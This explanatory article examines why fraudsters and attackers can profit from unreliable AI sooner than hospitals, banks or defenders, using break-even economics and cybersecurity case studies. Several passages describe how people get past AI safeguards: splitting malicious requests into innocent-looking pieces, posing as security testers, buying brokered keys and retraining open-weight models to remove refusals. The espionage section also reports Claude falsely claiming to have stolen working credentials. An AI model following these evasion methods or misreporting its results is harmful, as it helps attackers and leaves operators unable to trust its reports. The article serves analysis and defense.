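# Asymmetric Tolerance for Failure Between Malicious and Responsible AI Developers

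## What does it mean to tolerate failure, and who does?

Asymmetric tolerance for failure is the idea, from the study of AI misuse and computer security, that AI mistakes harm some users much more than others. A hospital that relies on a faulty AI summary may injure a patient and be held responsible. A fraudster whose AI-written message fails to convince anyone loses almost nothing and sends another. A system too unreliable for the hospital may therefore already be profitable for the fraudster, and criminals may profit from new AI before careful organisations can. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, since one that does not bear the consequences of failures can release sooner than one that stops to test.

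Tolerance for failure here means how often a system can fail before its operator is better off not using it. It depends largely on how much the operator, not any victim, loses when the system fails.

One Dutch academic hospital has a low tolerance for failure. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 discharge letters written by the hospital's doctors with versions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model built into its record system. Clinicians who did not know which were which gave both sets a median score of 14 out of 15. But both reviewers of a letter would have relied on it in 95.5% of cases when a doctor wrote it and in 85.3% when the model did, and they rejected nine of the model's letters outright. In the version now in routine use, clinicians must review and edit every draft, because nobody knows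 in advance which ones are bad.

Even small error rates add up in medicine. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to matter to a patient's care, which is about one serious error in every 155 sentences. If such errors fell at random, about one in eight twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one.

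*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a fraudster that could tolerate failure. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, while Claude operated about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages and held conversations with at least 25,000 people, who paid for more messages when their allowance ran out. The studio failed when a user noticed the bot, but it then lost little more than that user's future payments. The operators expected such failures. Their software tracked which users had grown suspicious, and they hired real people for the video calls that Claude could not make.

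The same studio was careful with Apple and Google, whose app stores could have removed its products. It wrote code that changed what its apps displayed during store review, and it varied the apps' internals so that automated checks would not link them. Tolerance for failure therefore depends more on the task than on the type of person. The two operators also used different models for different work, so comparing them illustrates the claim but does not prove it.

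The clearest published statement of the claim comes from computer security. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) wrote that attackers have "much higher error tolerance when adopting new technologies". They argued that an attacker can rerun or adjust a failed attack "with minimal consequences", whereas a false alarm from a defender's AI disrupts normal work and a single missed intrusion can undo the whole defence. Attackers can therefore adopt a technology while it is still immature. The paper did not measure either side's tolerance. The National Academies, in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), likewise expect near-term advances to favour attackers, but *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which tested AI agents in attack-and-defence contests, found the two sides nearly equal under realistic constraints.

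### Error, indifference and impunity

"Minimal consequences" can mean that a retry takes little time or money, or that nobody punishes the attempt. Discussions of criminals and AI often add that criminals do not care whom they hurt. The dating-app studio seems to have had all three advantages at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but in other cases an actor has only some of them.

Many lawful people get value from output that mostly fails. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study of junk email, cites an average response rate of 2.15% for ordinary direct mail, so a respectable catalogue company can expect about 98 of every 100 letters to fail. Spammers could survive on an almost negligible response rate because sending a million emails cost them under $80, compared with at least $250 for a thousand pieces of post.

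Careful, lawful users of AI can also tolerate many errors when its output is easy to check. *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, a personal blog post that otherwise agrees with Guo and colleagues, describes Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that found an exploitable flaw in the widely used database software SQLite. Automated testing tools and human reviewers checked the agent's claims before anyone relied on them. Wrong guesses used some computing and some of the reviewers' attention, and Google could benefit from the correct one without malice or protection from the law.

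Attackers who are indifferent to harm can also have very little tolerance for error. State hacking groups set out to damage their targets, and foreign courts seldom reach them. Yet a Lawfare article argues that for the most advanced groups, AI automation adds a risk of failure and may leave them less effective than working by hand. A panel quoted in the Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* explains that intelligence operations often have a narrow window, and that a failed one exposes sources and techniques that took years to acquire.

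That argument has limits. Anthropic also describes a group, which it links to Russian state espionage, that automated much of its work with AI. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until none of them raised an alarm. The operators staged the malware for use only after it passed these tests. Like Google, the group put effort into catching errors in private instead of ignoring them.

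Impunity is distinct from both malice and tolerance for failure. A two-person nonprofit with an empty bank account that is about to publish a model is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for the harm it might cause, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly deters it. Its founders may still hold the model back because they do not want anyone hurt, and they may have no use for a system that often fails. Conversely, a fraudster in a country with effective police is as malicious as any other but has more to fear from a botched attempt. Guo and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that, as law enforcement matures, heavier penalties could give attackers more to lose from failure.

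Impunity thus makes failure easier to tolerate, but punishment is only one of the losses a failed attempt can bring. Arresting more fraudsters would not make the next message more expensive to generate. A spam filter that made each victim more expensive to reach would work even against fraudsters whom no court could prosecute.

### Builders, adapters and users

The claim covers several kinds of actor, and they differ in what they can do as well as in what they want.

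A careful developer delays or limits a release when tests show a serious risk to others. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) recounts that the company gave a small group of large US technology firms early access through Project Glasswing, letting them look for flaws in their own products.

A reckless developer is a lawful company that releases despite such risks, without intending the harm. A possible example is the developer of Grok, the chatbot integrated with the social network X. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes Grok's image generator as promoted for making sexualised content with very few restrictions. In early 2026 users made non-consensual sexualised and violent images of real people with it, and critics called for a ban on the whole platform.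 Whether the developer was reckless depends on what it knew beforehand, which the paper does not try to establish.

A malicious developer builds or adapts an AI system to commit crime or do harm. In practice, hardly any train their own rival to ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues, who studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, judge that essentially nobody there has the money or knowledge to develop a leading model. People there adapt what technology companies and open-source researchers have made.

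The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one example, a toolkit called Xanthorox. Its sellers advertised it as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages, but Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial and third-party products, including Google's Gemini.

Many criminals use a model without adapting it. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) uses Hayward and Maas's classification, which separates crimes *with* AI, crimes *against* AI systems and crimes *by* AI. Using a chatbot to write scam messages falls in the first category, arguably the most common. The line between user and malicious developer is blurry. The dating-app studio, for example, did not alter a model, as far as Anthropic reports, but it built an elaborate deceptive system around one.

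Most of the evidence on tolerance for failure concerns attackers and users of AI, and little of it concerns the developers of leading models. A finding that fraudsters tolerate a clumsy chatbot is, by itself, weak evidence of how an AI company decides when to release one. Applying the finding to companies also requires an argument about who bears the consequences when a lawful firm's product hurts somebody.

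### How a model reaches a criminal

Most leading commercial models run on computers that the developer controls. Customers use them through an account or an API key, a password-like code that gives a program access to the model and identifies the customer to bill. Because every request passes through these computers, the developer can apply safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts.

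The simplest way to get access to an AI model is to pay for it or to use someone else's paid access. *AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes sellers on underground markets offering brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Anthropic found that the dating-app studio rotated through access bought from Chinese resellers. In another of Anthropic's cases, data thieves stole an API key in one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

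Bans are slow to stop people who expect them. After Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to its models, the operator returned within days. Anthropic does not accuse those scientists of meaning harm, but anyone could use the same method.

A user with an account may still have to get past refusals and filters, usually by hiding what a request is for. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the user split the work into innocent-looking pieces. The virology platform instead used a competitor's more permissive model for the questions that Claude would refuse. A user who can switch models may therefore be limited only by the weakest safeguards on the market.

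An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot watch how people use their copies and has no account to ban. The downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but users can retrain it to remove them. Hughes and colleagues describe a method of light retraining that works on consumer hardware, and cite a study that found child-abuse communities using it to get around restrictions.

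A case from Mali shows that the effect of a ban depends on where the model runs. According to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to write software for a surveillance platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform itself ran on locally installed models, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, the engineering help ended but the platform was unaffected.

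The remaining route is to steal a closed model's weights, which would give the thief the model's full abilities without the developer's monitoring. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on leading models during 2025 by the state-linked hacking and influence groups it tracks. It did see frequent distillation, in which someone asks a model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba is a lawful company, but Anthropic warns that a model distilled this way does not inherit the original's safeguards. If the maker of such a model publishes its weights, criminals can get some of the original's abilities without stealing anything.

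### What the claim predicts

If a difference in tolerance for failure matters as much as the claim suggests, criminals should have an unusually short diffusion lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its availability to a given group. But a group can have access to a model without using it. A hospital and a fraudster can often open an account on the same day, so it is more informative to compare how soon each starts using the model and whether each benefits from it.

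Safety norms are also likely to weaken. If a developer holds back a risky capability and a rival then releases it without penalty, the first developer has put itself at a disadvantage and prevented little. After this happens a few times, its managers may find it hard to defend another delay. This prediction assumes that reckless developers escape the consequences of the harm they do, which depends on how courts, customers and regulators respond.

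Competition between laboratories should also grow more dangerous, because firms that test for longer would fall behind firms that do not, and might then cut their testing to keep up. Criminals have almost no direct part in this competition because they are not trying to build the best model, so their tolerance for failure cannot by itself speed it up. Any pressure to move faster has to come from lawful companies that lose little when they fail.

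## When is an unreliable AI system worth using?

All of these predictions depend on how far apart the fraudster's and the hospital's requirements really are. A short calculation gives a first idea.

Suppose that every attempt with an AI system costs its operator a small amount c, mostly for computing. With probability p the attempt succeeds and brings in a gain V. Otherwise it fails and the operator loses a further amount L, the failure cost. On average an attempt is worth

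pV − (1 − p)L − c

and using the system pays if the result is at least zero. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(V + L) ≥ L + c, and therefore

break-even success rate = (L + c) / (V + L).

The figures in the following cases are invented.

| Invented case | Gain from a success (V) | Failure cost (L) | Cost per attempt (c) | Break-even success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scammer who loses nothing by failing | $500 | $0 | $0.05 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
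| Scammer who loses an account with each failure | $500 | $5 | $0.05 | 1% |
| Bank that blocks suspicious accounts automatically | $20 | $2,000 | $0.05 | about 99% |

A scammer can send 10,000 messages for $500, and taking $500 from a single victim covers the cost. A bank that uses AI to block accounts taken over by thieves saves $20 on average for each correct block, but loses $2,000 in compensation, staff time and lost business when it blocks an honest customer. One mistake cancels the gain from 100 correct blocks. If each system succeeded 95% of the time, the bank would lose about $81 per block, while the scammer would make about $475 per message.

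The second scammer differs from the first only in losing a $5 account each time a message fails, but this raises the break-even success rate a hundredfold. At one success in 10,000, the scammer would lose about $50,000 in accounts for every $500 gained from a victim. Adding the same $5 to the bank's loss per failure would barely change its break-even rate. A very low threshold is therefore fragile, because it depends on L being close to zero. How often that is true of real criminals is an empirical question.

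The formula can also give the largest failure cost at which a system with a known success rate is still worth using. At a 95% success rate, the bank's system would be worth using only if a mistaken block cost less than $379. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) similarly calculates a break-even loss for results wrongly accepted by the software that plans and checks an AI agent's work.

### What spam and scams cost

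Spammers resemble the first scammer. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues measured spammers' success rate by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to send junk email. Storm's controllers passed instructions to the sending machines through intermediary computers. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and altered the instructions so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the criminals' websites. Visitors to the fake pharmacy could fill a shopping basket, but they got an error page when they tried to pay.

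Over 26 days, Storm's machines received orders to send almost 350 million of the altered pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The links brought 10,522 visits to the site, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails, and the purchases would have totaled $2,731.88.

The campaign earned too little to cover the usual price of sending spam. If the spammer kept half of each sale, as Kanich and colleagues assumed, the value of a success (V) was about $49. At just under $80 per million emails, the cost per attempt (c) was less than a hundredth of a cent, so the spammer needed one sale in roughly 610,000 emails to break even. The campaign made sales at about a twentieth of that rate. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves and paying only for the network's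 upkeep, which they guessed was about the wages of two or three good programmers. They warned against applying their success rate to other campaigns. Still, when successes are this rare, even a tiny cost per attempt can make an attack unprofitable.

In many frauds, sending the message also takes less work than handling the replies. In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. Everyone who replies takes up hours of the scammer's time, including those who eventually see through the story. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, built a theory on this in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). Like security engineers, whose alarms can go off when there is no intruder, scammers have to deal with false positives, which for them are people who take up effort and never pay.

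Herley calculated that a scammer profits from pursuing everybody only if the share of people who would pay is more than C/(G + C), where G is the net gain from a victim and C is the loss on anyone else. Substituting G = V − c and C = L + c gives the break-even formula above. If one person in 100 would pay, the net gain from a victim must be more than 99 times the loss on a wasted attempt.

When pursuing everybody is unprofitable, the scammer has to choose targets, and Herley argues that the absurd story is a way to do this. Most people recognise it and delete the email, so those who reply are the most gullible. A more believable email would attract more victims, but it would also attract many more people who waste the scammer's time and then back out.

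This problem gets worse quickly as potential victims become rarer. In one of Herley's examples, a victim brings in nine times what a wasted attempt costs. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the scammer does best by pursuing 82% of the potential victims and 18% of everyone else. If one in a hundred is, the scammer does best by pursuing 34% of the potential victims and 1.3% of everyone else. So when potential victims become ten times rarer, the number of actual victims falls by a factor of about 24. The exact numbers depend on how well the scammer can tell the two groups apart, which Herley had to assume.

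The explanation of the emails themselves is less certain. Herley found that 51% of the scam emails in an online catalogue mentioned Nigeria, but had no data on which emails made money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that beginners may be copying an easy format that worked in the past, and that most of them may fail. Under either explanation, wasted conversations would be a problem for scammers.

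A run of failures can ruin a scammer whose scheme is profitable on average. Herley considers an attacker who starts with $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success each time. The attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding the first victim. To tolerate frequent failure, an attacker therefore needs savings as well as a low break-even success rate.

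### What language models change

A language model that can hold the conversation, as Claude did for the dating-app studio, does much of the work that takes up the scammer's time in Herley's account. When a wasted conversation costs a few cents instead of taking hours, a scammer can pursue less gullible people and has less need for an absurd story to put them off.

The same change could affect attacks that require research on each victim. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) distinguishes attacks that scale, such as spam, from attacks that take about the same amount of work for each additional target. A criminal who studies an executive's job and colleagues before writing an email may succeed more often, but has to repeat the research for the next executive. This has protected most people from carefully planned attacks, because targeting any one of them isn't worth the effort.

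Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models could remove that protection. They calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Criminals have usually had to choose between a large profit from each of a few victims and a small one from each of many. If a model could read every message on every stolen computer and look for the most valuable secret on each, one criminal could blackmail thousands of people over different things.

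They also argue that errors matter little here. If 10% of attempted attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the value falls by only 10%. That is true of revenue when L is zero, but profit can fall much further. An attack that costs $950 to run and would have earned $1,000 loses $50 if a tenth of the revenue disappears.

In one of their own experiments, Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool cost $1.50 and found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% of its guesses correct. A language model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with more than 95% correct. They estimated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that someone would remove the wrong guesses for free.

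In another test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 little-used browser extensions for $270. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers had to check each report by hand and confirmed 19, of which only three were serious. They thought it highly unlikely that such a search would be profitable at that price, but expected cheaper models to change this.

By October 2025 an attack of this general kind could just about break even. In a simulation, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working on a project with Anthropic, ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 once against each of 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). The agent found two flaws worth $3,694 in total, and its runs cost $3,476. With V at $1,847 and c at $1.22, the break-even rate was one success in 1,514 runs, and the agent achieved one in 1,425. A failure cost of eight cents per unsuccessful run would have eliminated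 the profit.

Two successes are too few to establish a rate, and the costs exclude the time spent building the agent. But at least one of the flaws was worth money, since an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

Costs were also falling fast. Across four generations of Claude models, the typical amount of text a model processed per successful attack fell by about 70%. A similar fall in c would have lowered the break-even rate in the GPT-5 test to about one in 5,000. Success rates have risen too. In later tests by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview beat every other model tested on an updated version of the project's benchmark.

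Lower model prices help criminals less with the parts of a crime that the AI system does not carry out. Bank passwords are easier to steal than the money in the accounts, because banks can reverse most transfers (Herley 2016). Thieves need "money mules", people who receive a stolen payment and send it on in a form that the bank cannot recover, and each mule is useful only once or twice. In the formula, p should therefore be the chance that the operator ends up with the money, which can stay low even when the AI system does its own part perfectly.

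### Trying again

An operator who fails can often try again. If each attempt independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 5%, that chance reaches about half after 14 attempts and 90% after 45.

Sometimes, though, a failure ends the campaign. Carlini and colleagues describe criminals who take over someone's computer and use it to send malicious messages to that person's contacts. Any contact who recognizes the message as malicious may warn the owner, and the criminals then lose access to the computer.

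Let d be the chance that a failure ends the campaign. The operator either succeeds at once, with chance p, or fails, survives and starts again, with chance (1 − p)(1 − d). If S is the chance of succeeding eventually, then S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With a success rate (p) of 5% and a risk of discovery (d) of 2%, the attacker eventually succeeds about 72% of the time. If d is 20%, that falls to about 21%. Doubling p to 10% would then raise the attacker's chance of eventual success to only 36%, and halving d to 10% would raise it almost as much. These figures favor the attacker because the formula allows unlimited attempts and leaves out their cost.

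The Golden Gate Institute gives an everyday example of such a risk. An employee reports a scam email, and an administrator writes a filter that blocks later ones. The spammer can start again at another organisation if the two organisations do not share information about attacks. Storm's machines met a similar response quickly. Kanich and colleagues report that, of the machines that were blacklisted only after they had started sending spam, half were blacklisted within an hour and a half.

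Retries also help less when an AI system keeps making the same mistake. Suppose it always fails on half of its targets and has a 10% chance of success per attempt on the others. Its average success rate on a first attempt is still 5%, but 45 attempts on one target succeed about half the time, compared with 90% when the attempts were independent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) accounts for the fact that tools that check an agent's work may also make correlated errors from one use to the next.

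A scammer whose AI system fails on one target can try another. Guo and colleagues note that an attack that fails against one system may succeed against another. A bank, however, has to make the right decision about each account, and a hospital cannot exchange a difficult patient for an easier one.

The operator must also be able to recognise a success. A scammer knows a message worked when the money arrives, but a bank employee may have to investigate each account to tell whether the system was right. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost of repeating a step until a perfect checker accepts the result. For a single step, it is (c + v)/p, where c is the cost of one attempt, v is the cost of one check, and p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If an attempt costs five cents and succeeds 5% of the time, a correct answer costs $1 on average when checking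 is free and $101 when each check takes $5 of an employee's time.

Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose again that 5% of the answers are right, and that a checker accepts all of these along with 5% of the wrong ones. Nearly half of the answers it accepts will then be wrong. To reach the bank's 99%, the checker could accept only about one in every 1,900 wrong answers. More attempts raise the chance that at least one answer is right, but *RoboVerify* (2026), a study of robots recovering from failed tasks, explains that the benefit depends on how well the checker can identify a right answer.

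### How long the head start lasts

If an AI system gets steadily more reliable, the scammer can start using it long before the bank. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it fails half the time today and that its failure rate halves every six months. The scammer can begin at once. The bank has to wait until the failure rate drops below 1%, which takes nearly three years. If the failure rate halved every three months, the wait would be less than a year and a half. The head start depends on how quickly the system improves as well as on the difference between the failure rates the two can tolerate.

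Longer tasks make the requirements harder to meet for both the scammer and the bank, but especially for the bank. *RoboVerify* treats a task as a series of steps that must all succeed, so their probabilities of success multiply. In a task of 20 independent steps, the scammer could break even if each step worked 63% of the time, while the bank would need each step to work about 99.95% of the time. An AI agent could therefore be useful for a long fraud when it was still too unreliable for an equally long job at a bank.

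An AI system can pass the break-even rate and still not be worth switching to. The scammer may already have a template that works just as well, in which case the AI system adds nothing. V should therefore be the gain over the operator's existing method, which may be small for a criminal with cheap tools. The two success rates also measure different things. The scammer's depends heavily on how many people are willing to believe a stranger, so a better AI system may raise it only a little.

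The bank can shorten its wait by giving the system a less dangerous job. If the system texted customers to ask them to confirm a payment, a mistake might cost $2 in annoyance instead of $2,000. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even rate would fall from 99% to about 9%. Human review can also help if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that this will become harder as computing gets cheaper and expert attention does not, and predicts that firms will face growing pressure to skip the checks.

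The scammer's head start on a task ends once the system is reliable enough for the bank to use. By then, a newer system may be able to attempt a harder task but still fail most of the time, and the scammer can again start using it before the bank does.

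## Does AI that often errs help attackers before defenders?

Computer security is a good place to look for this kind of head start, because attackers and defenders often use the same AI tools on the same software. A model that finds a flaw in a web server can help the server's owner repair it or help a criminal break in. Guo and colleagues list many such abilities, including testing a network's defences and working out how an unfamiliar program works. If both sides have the same tool, any advantage must come from what each can do with its answers, right or wrong. They predict that attackers will benefit more in the short term, largely because of three asymmetries.

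### Unequal costs, slow repairs and the need for reliability

Failure harms defenders more than it harms attackers, and this applies to faulty repairs as well as to missed intrusions and false alarms. A patch (a change meant to remove a flaw from a program) may leave the flaw in place or break something else, so somebody has to check an AI-written patch before it goes onto working computers. An attacker whose AI-written code crashes can ask for another version.

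Defenders also have to stop every attack, because an attacker may need only one to work. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and closes a million possible ways into a system, and a much weaker attacking AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if a single one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of being on the defender's list, at least one would still be open about 63% of the time. But if the stronger AI finds everything that the weaker one can find, the attacker has no way in. Guo and colleagues suspect that the randomness of AI output could help attackers, because two searches of the same program may turn up different flaws.

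Repair is also slow. Once a patch exists, an organisation has to test it, resolve conflicts with its other software, install it everywhere and check that everything still works. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 presentation by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, which found that hospital systems take 471 days on average to deploy a fix. ARPA-H explains that hospitals have huge numbers of connected devices, limited IT resources and little tolerance for switching equipment off to test a patch, whereas the more active makers of consumer products fix theirs in days or weeks. During the delay, an attacker can study the published patch, work out which flaw it removes and attack anyone who has not installed it. Some old systems never get a patch.

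The remaining asymmetry is that attackers care most about scale and defenders about reliability. Attackers may target thousands or millions of machines at once, as the operators of the Mirai network of hijacked devices did, so they can succeed even if they fail on most of them. But a company's staff cannot safely leave a malware detector unsupervised if it gives no reason for blocking a program and nobody can predict when it will be wrong. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 mistakes a day at a company that checks a million files daily.

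More reliable AI would reduce false alarms and bad patches. It would help less with slow repair, because a hospital that takes over a year to install a patch stays exposed that whole time, even if the patch is perfect. But the delay is partly due to low tolerance for failure, since some of that time is spent checking that the patch breaks nothing.

Guo and colleagues expected defenders to gain ground later, as AI developers gave them early access to new models, AI became able to write and verify patches, and safer ways of building software eliminated whole types of flaw. Large organisations also have more computing power and expertise than most attackers, and can set up several layers of defence. Smaller ones may struggle for longer, and some may give up protections they can no longer afford.

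The prediction rested more on reasoning than on evidence of damage. When Guo and colleagues wrote, most AI attacks on software had happened only in research, although criminals were already using AI against people on a large scale. Defensive tools were also weak. In one test of how well models find flaws in code, the best scored about 30% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms.

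### Why defenders move slowly

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI might change each. He found no single answer. Defenders have some natural advantages, such as being able to design their own networks and watch what happens on them, but he thinks they need reliability more than attackers do.

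His example of a damaging defensive mistake is an update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers in 2024. It crashed their computers, grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries, with no attacker involved. After an event like this, a company has good reason to test updates before installing them, even though it stays exposed to attackers while it tests.

Rules and approvals slow defenders further. Buying a new AI tool can take a long time, and staff may need permission to wipe an infected computer or change a spam filter's settings. A spy who has broken into a classified network can load an AI tool onto it without the paperwork the network's owner would need. Lohn argues that where approvals determine how quickly defenders can adopt AI, rapid progress helps attackers more, because they can adopt each new tool sooner. An organisation can shorten the wait by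 approving future versions of a product in advance, but it then risks approving a bad one. Attackers also face some bureaucracy, especially Western governments that try to follow international law.

Speed could also help defenders. Attackers are already fast, so Lohn suggests that defenders may have more to gain from automation, particularly if it makes them confident enough to install fixes sooner. He doubts that AI will quickly make the fixes themselves much safer. Teams of experts at large companies already write many of them, so an AI might have to outperform those experts to make a substantial difference.

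Lohn also accepts that attackers cannot always tolerate failure, since a failed attack may reveal their goals, their capabilities and the computers they work from.

Errors also limit how much of an attack people will hand over to AI. An attack on another country can provoke retaliation, and a commander may not trust an error-prone system to decide how far to go. Lohn thinks AI might have to be more reliable than human experts before commanders would trust it with that decision.

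### An espionage campaign that tolerated errors

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an operation that tested some of these ideas. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

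Claude also falsely claimed to have obtained working credentials, such as passwords, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Even so, Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". It gives no exact number, but five would be one in six of the 30 targets. Nobody knows how many of them the group would have broken into without AI, so this case doesn't show how much Claude helped.

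Checking Claude's work seems to have taken the group little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, the operators spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval for every 1 to 4 hours of Claude's work. In another, they spent 5 to 20 minutes for every 2 to 6 hours. An invented password is also easy to detect because it doesn't work. A defender who asks an AI whether a network is free of intruders has no equally quick way to test the answer.

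However, the operators rather than Claude decided whether to start a break-in, whether to use stolen credentials to move deeper into a network, and which data to take. This fits Lohn's view that attackers hesitate to delegate risky decisions to an unreliable system, although a spy agency might insist on the same approvals for its human hackers.

The group also suffered some of the exposure that Lohn describes, because its sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts and notified victims and authorities. It then built what it had learned into its detection systems. But the spying may have continued, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to some networks on to other teams. Anthropic could see only what happened through Claude, and it has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check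 its report.

### A contest under equal conditions

The near-equal result in *Cybersecurity AI* came from 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to attack each other's machine while protecting their own. Each team had two AI agents, one for attack and one for defence, both running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The attacking agent started with only its target's network address, while the defending agent had full administrator access to its team's machine.

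The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role. Who did better depends on what counts as a successful defence.

| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker gets into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repairs at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repairs a flaw and keeps every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both, and no attacker gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

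Defenders did clearly better than attackers when they only had to repair something. They did slightly worse than attackers when they also had to keep every service running, and worse still when they had to keep the attacker out for the whole match as well. Neither of these two differences was statistically significant, but 46 results are too few to rule out a large one. Under the strictest definition of defence, the data are consistent with anything from a lead of about 4 percentage points for defenders to a lead of about 30 points for attackers.

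The fall from 54.3% to 23.9% supports part of Guo and colleagues' argument. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and so interrupted services they had to keep running. Their team lost points for these errors, whereas a failed attack lost no points and cost very little money. The recorded cost of running all the agents, defenders included, was $194, or about $15 for each successful break-in.

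Giving both sides equal conditions makes the comparison fairer but removes much of what Guo and colleagues thought would hold defenders back. A defending agent had only one machine to protect and had advance notice of an attack. It could change the machine immediately, without asking permission or testing the patch elsewhere first. In a company, a faulty patch could stop thousands of people from working.

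Real attackers can also move on to another victim. If an attacker had a 28.3% chance of breaking into each of four similar machines, and the attempts were independent, they would get into at least one about 74% of the time. That may be the relevant number for a criminal who will take money from anyone.

The short matches probably limited attackers too. Only one of the 46 teams went beyond breaking in and took full control of its opponent's machine, which *Cybersecurity AI* attributes partly to the time limit. But longer matches would also have given defenders more time, including to repair what they had broken. Many companies also have monitoring and extra layers of protection that a single practice machine lacks.

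People also had to redirect agents that got stuck or strayed from the task in some matches. The paper's first two authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software that the paper urges defenders to adopt. The paper does not claim that its results apply everywhere, and it recommends adding realistic delays, such as staged testing of patches, to future contests.

### Have more reliable models closed the gap?

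Models have improved a great deal since these studies, so we can now ask whether defenders catch up when AI makes fewer mistakes. Writing patches was already becoming cheap before the newest models arrived. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the automated security systems competing in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and patched 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

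AI has also become more reliable at finding real flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. By 2 November 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real. The confirmed flaws include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers do not intend to fix, but a defender using these models would waste little time on flaws that do not exist.

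The models were less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers agreed with Mythos Preview's rating for 62.4% of 1,752 flaws it had rated high or critical. The rest were less serious or not real, so people still had to check each finding before deciding what to repair first.

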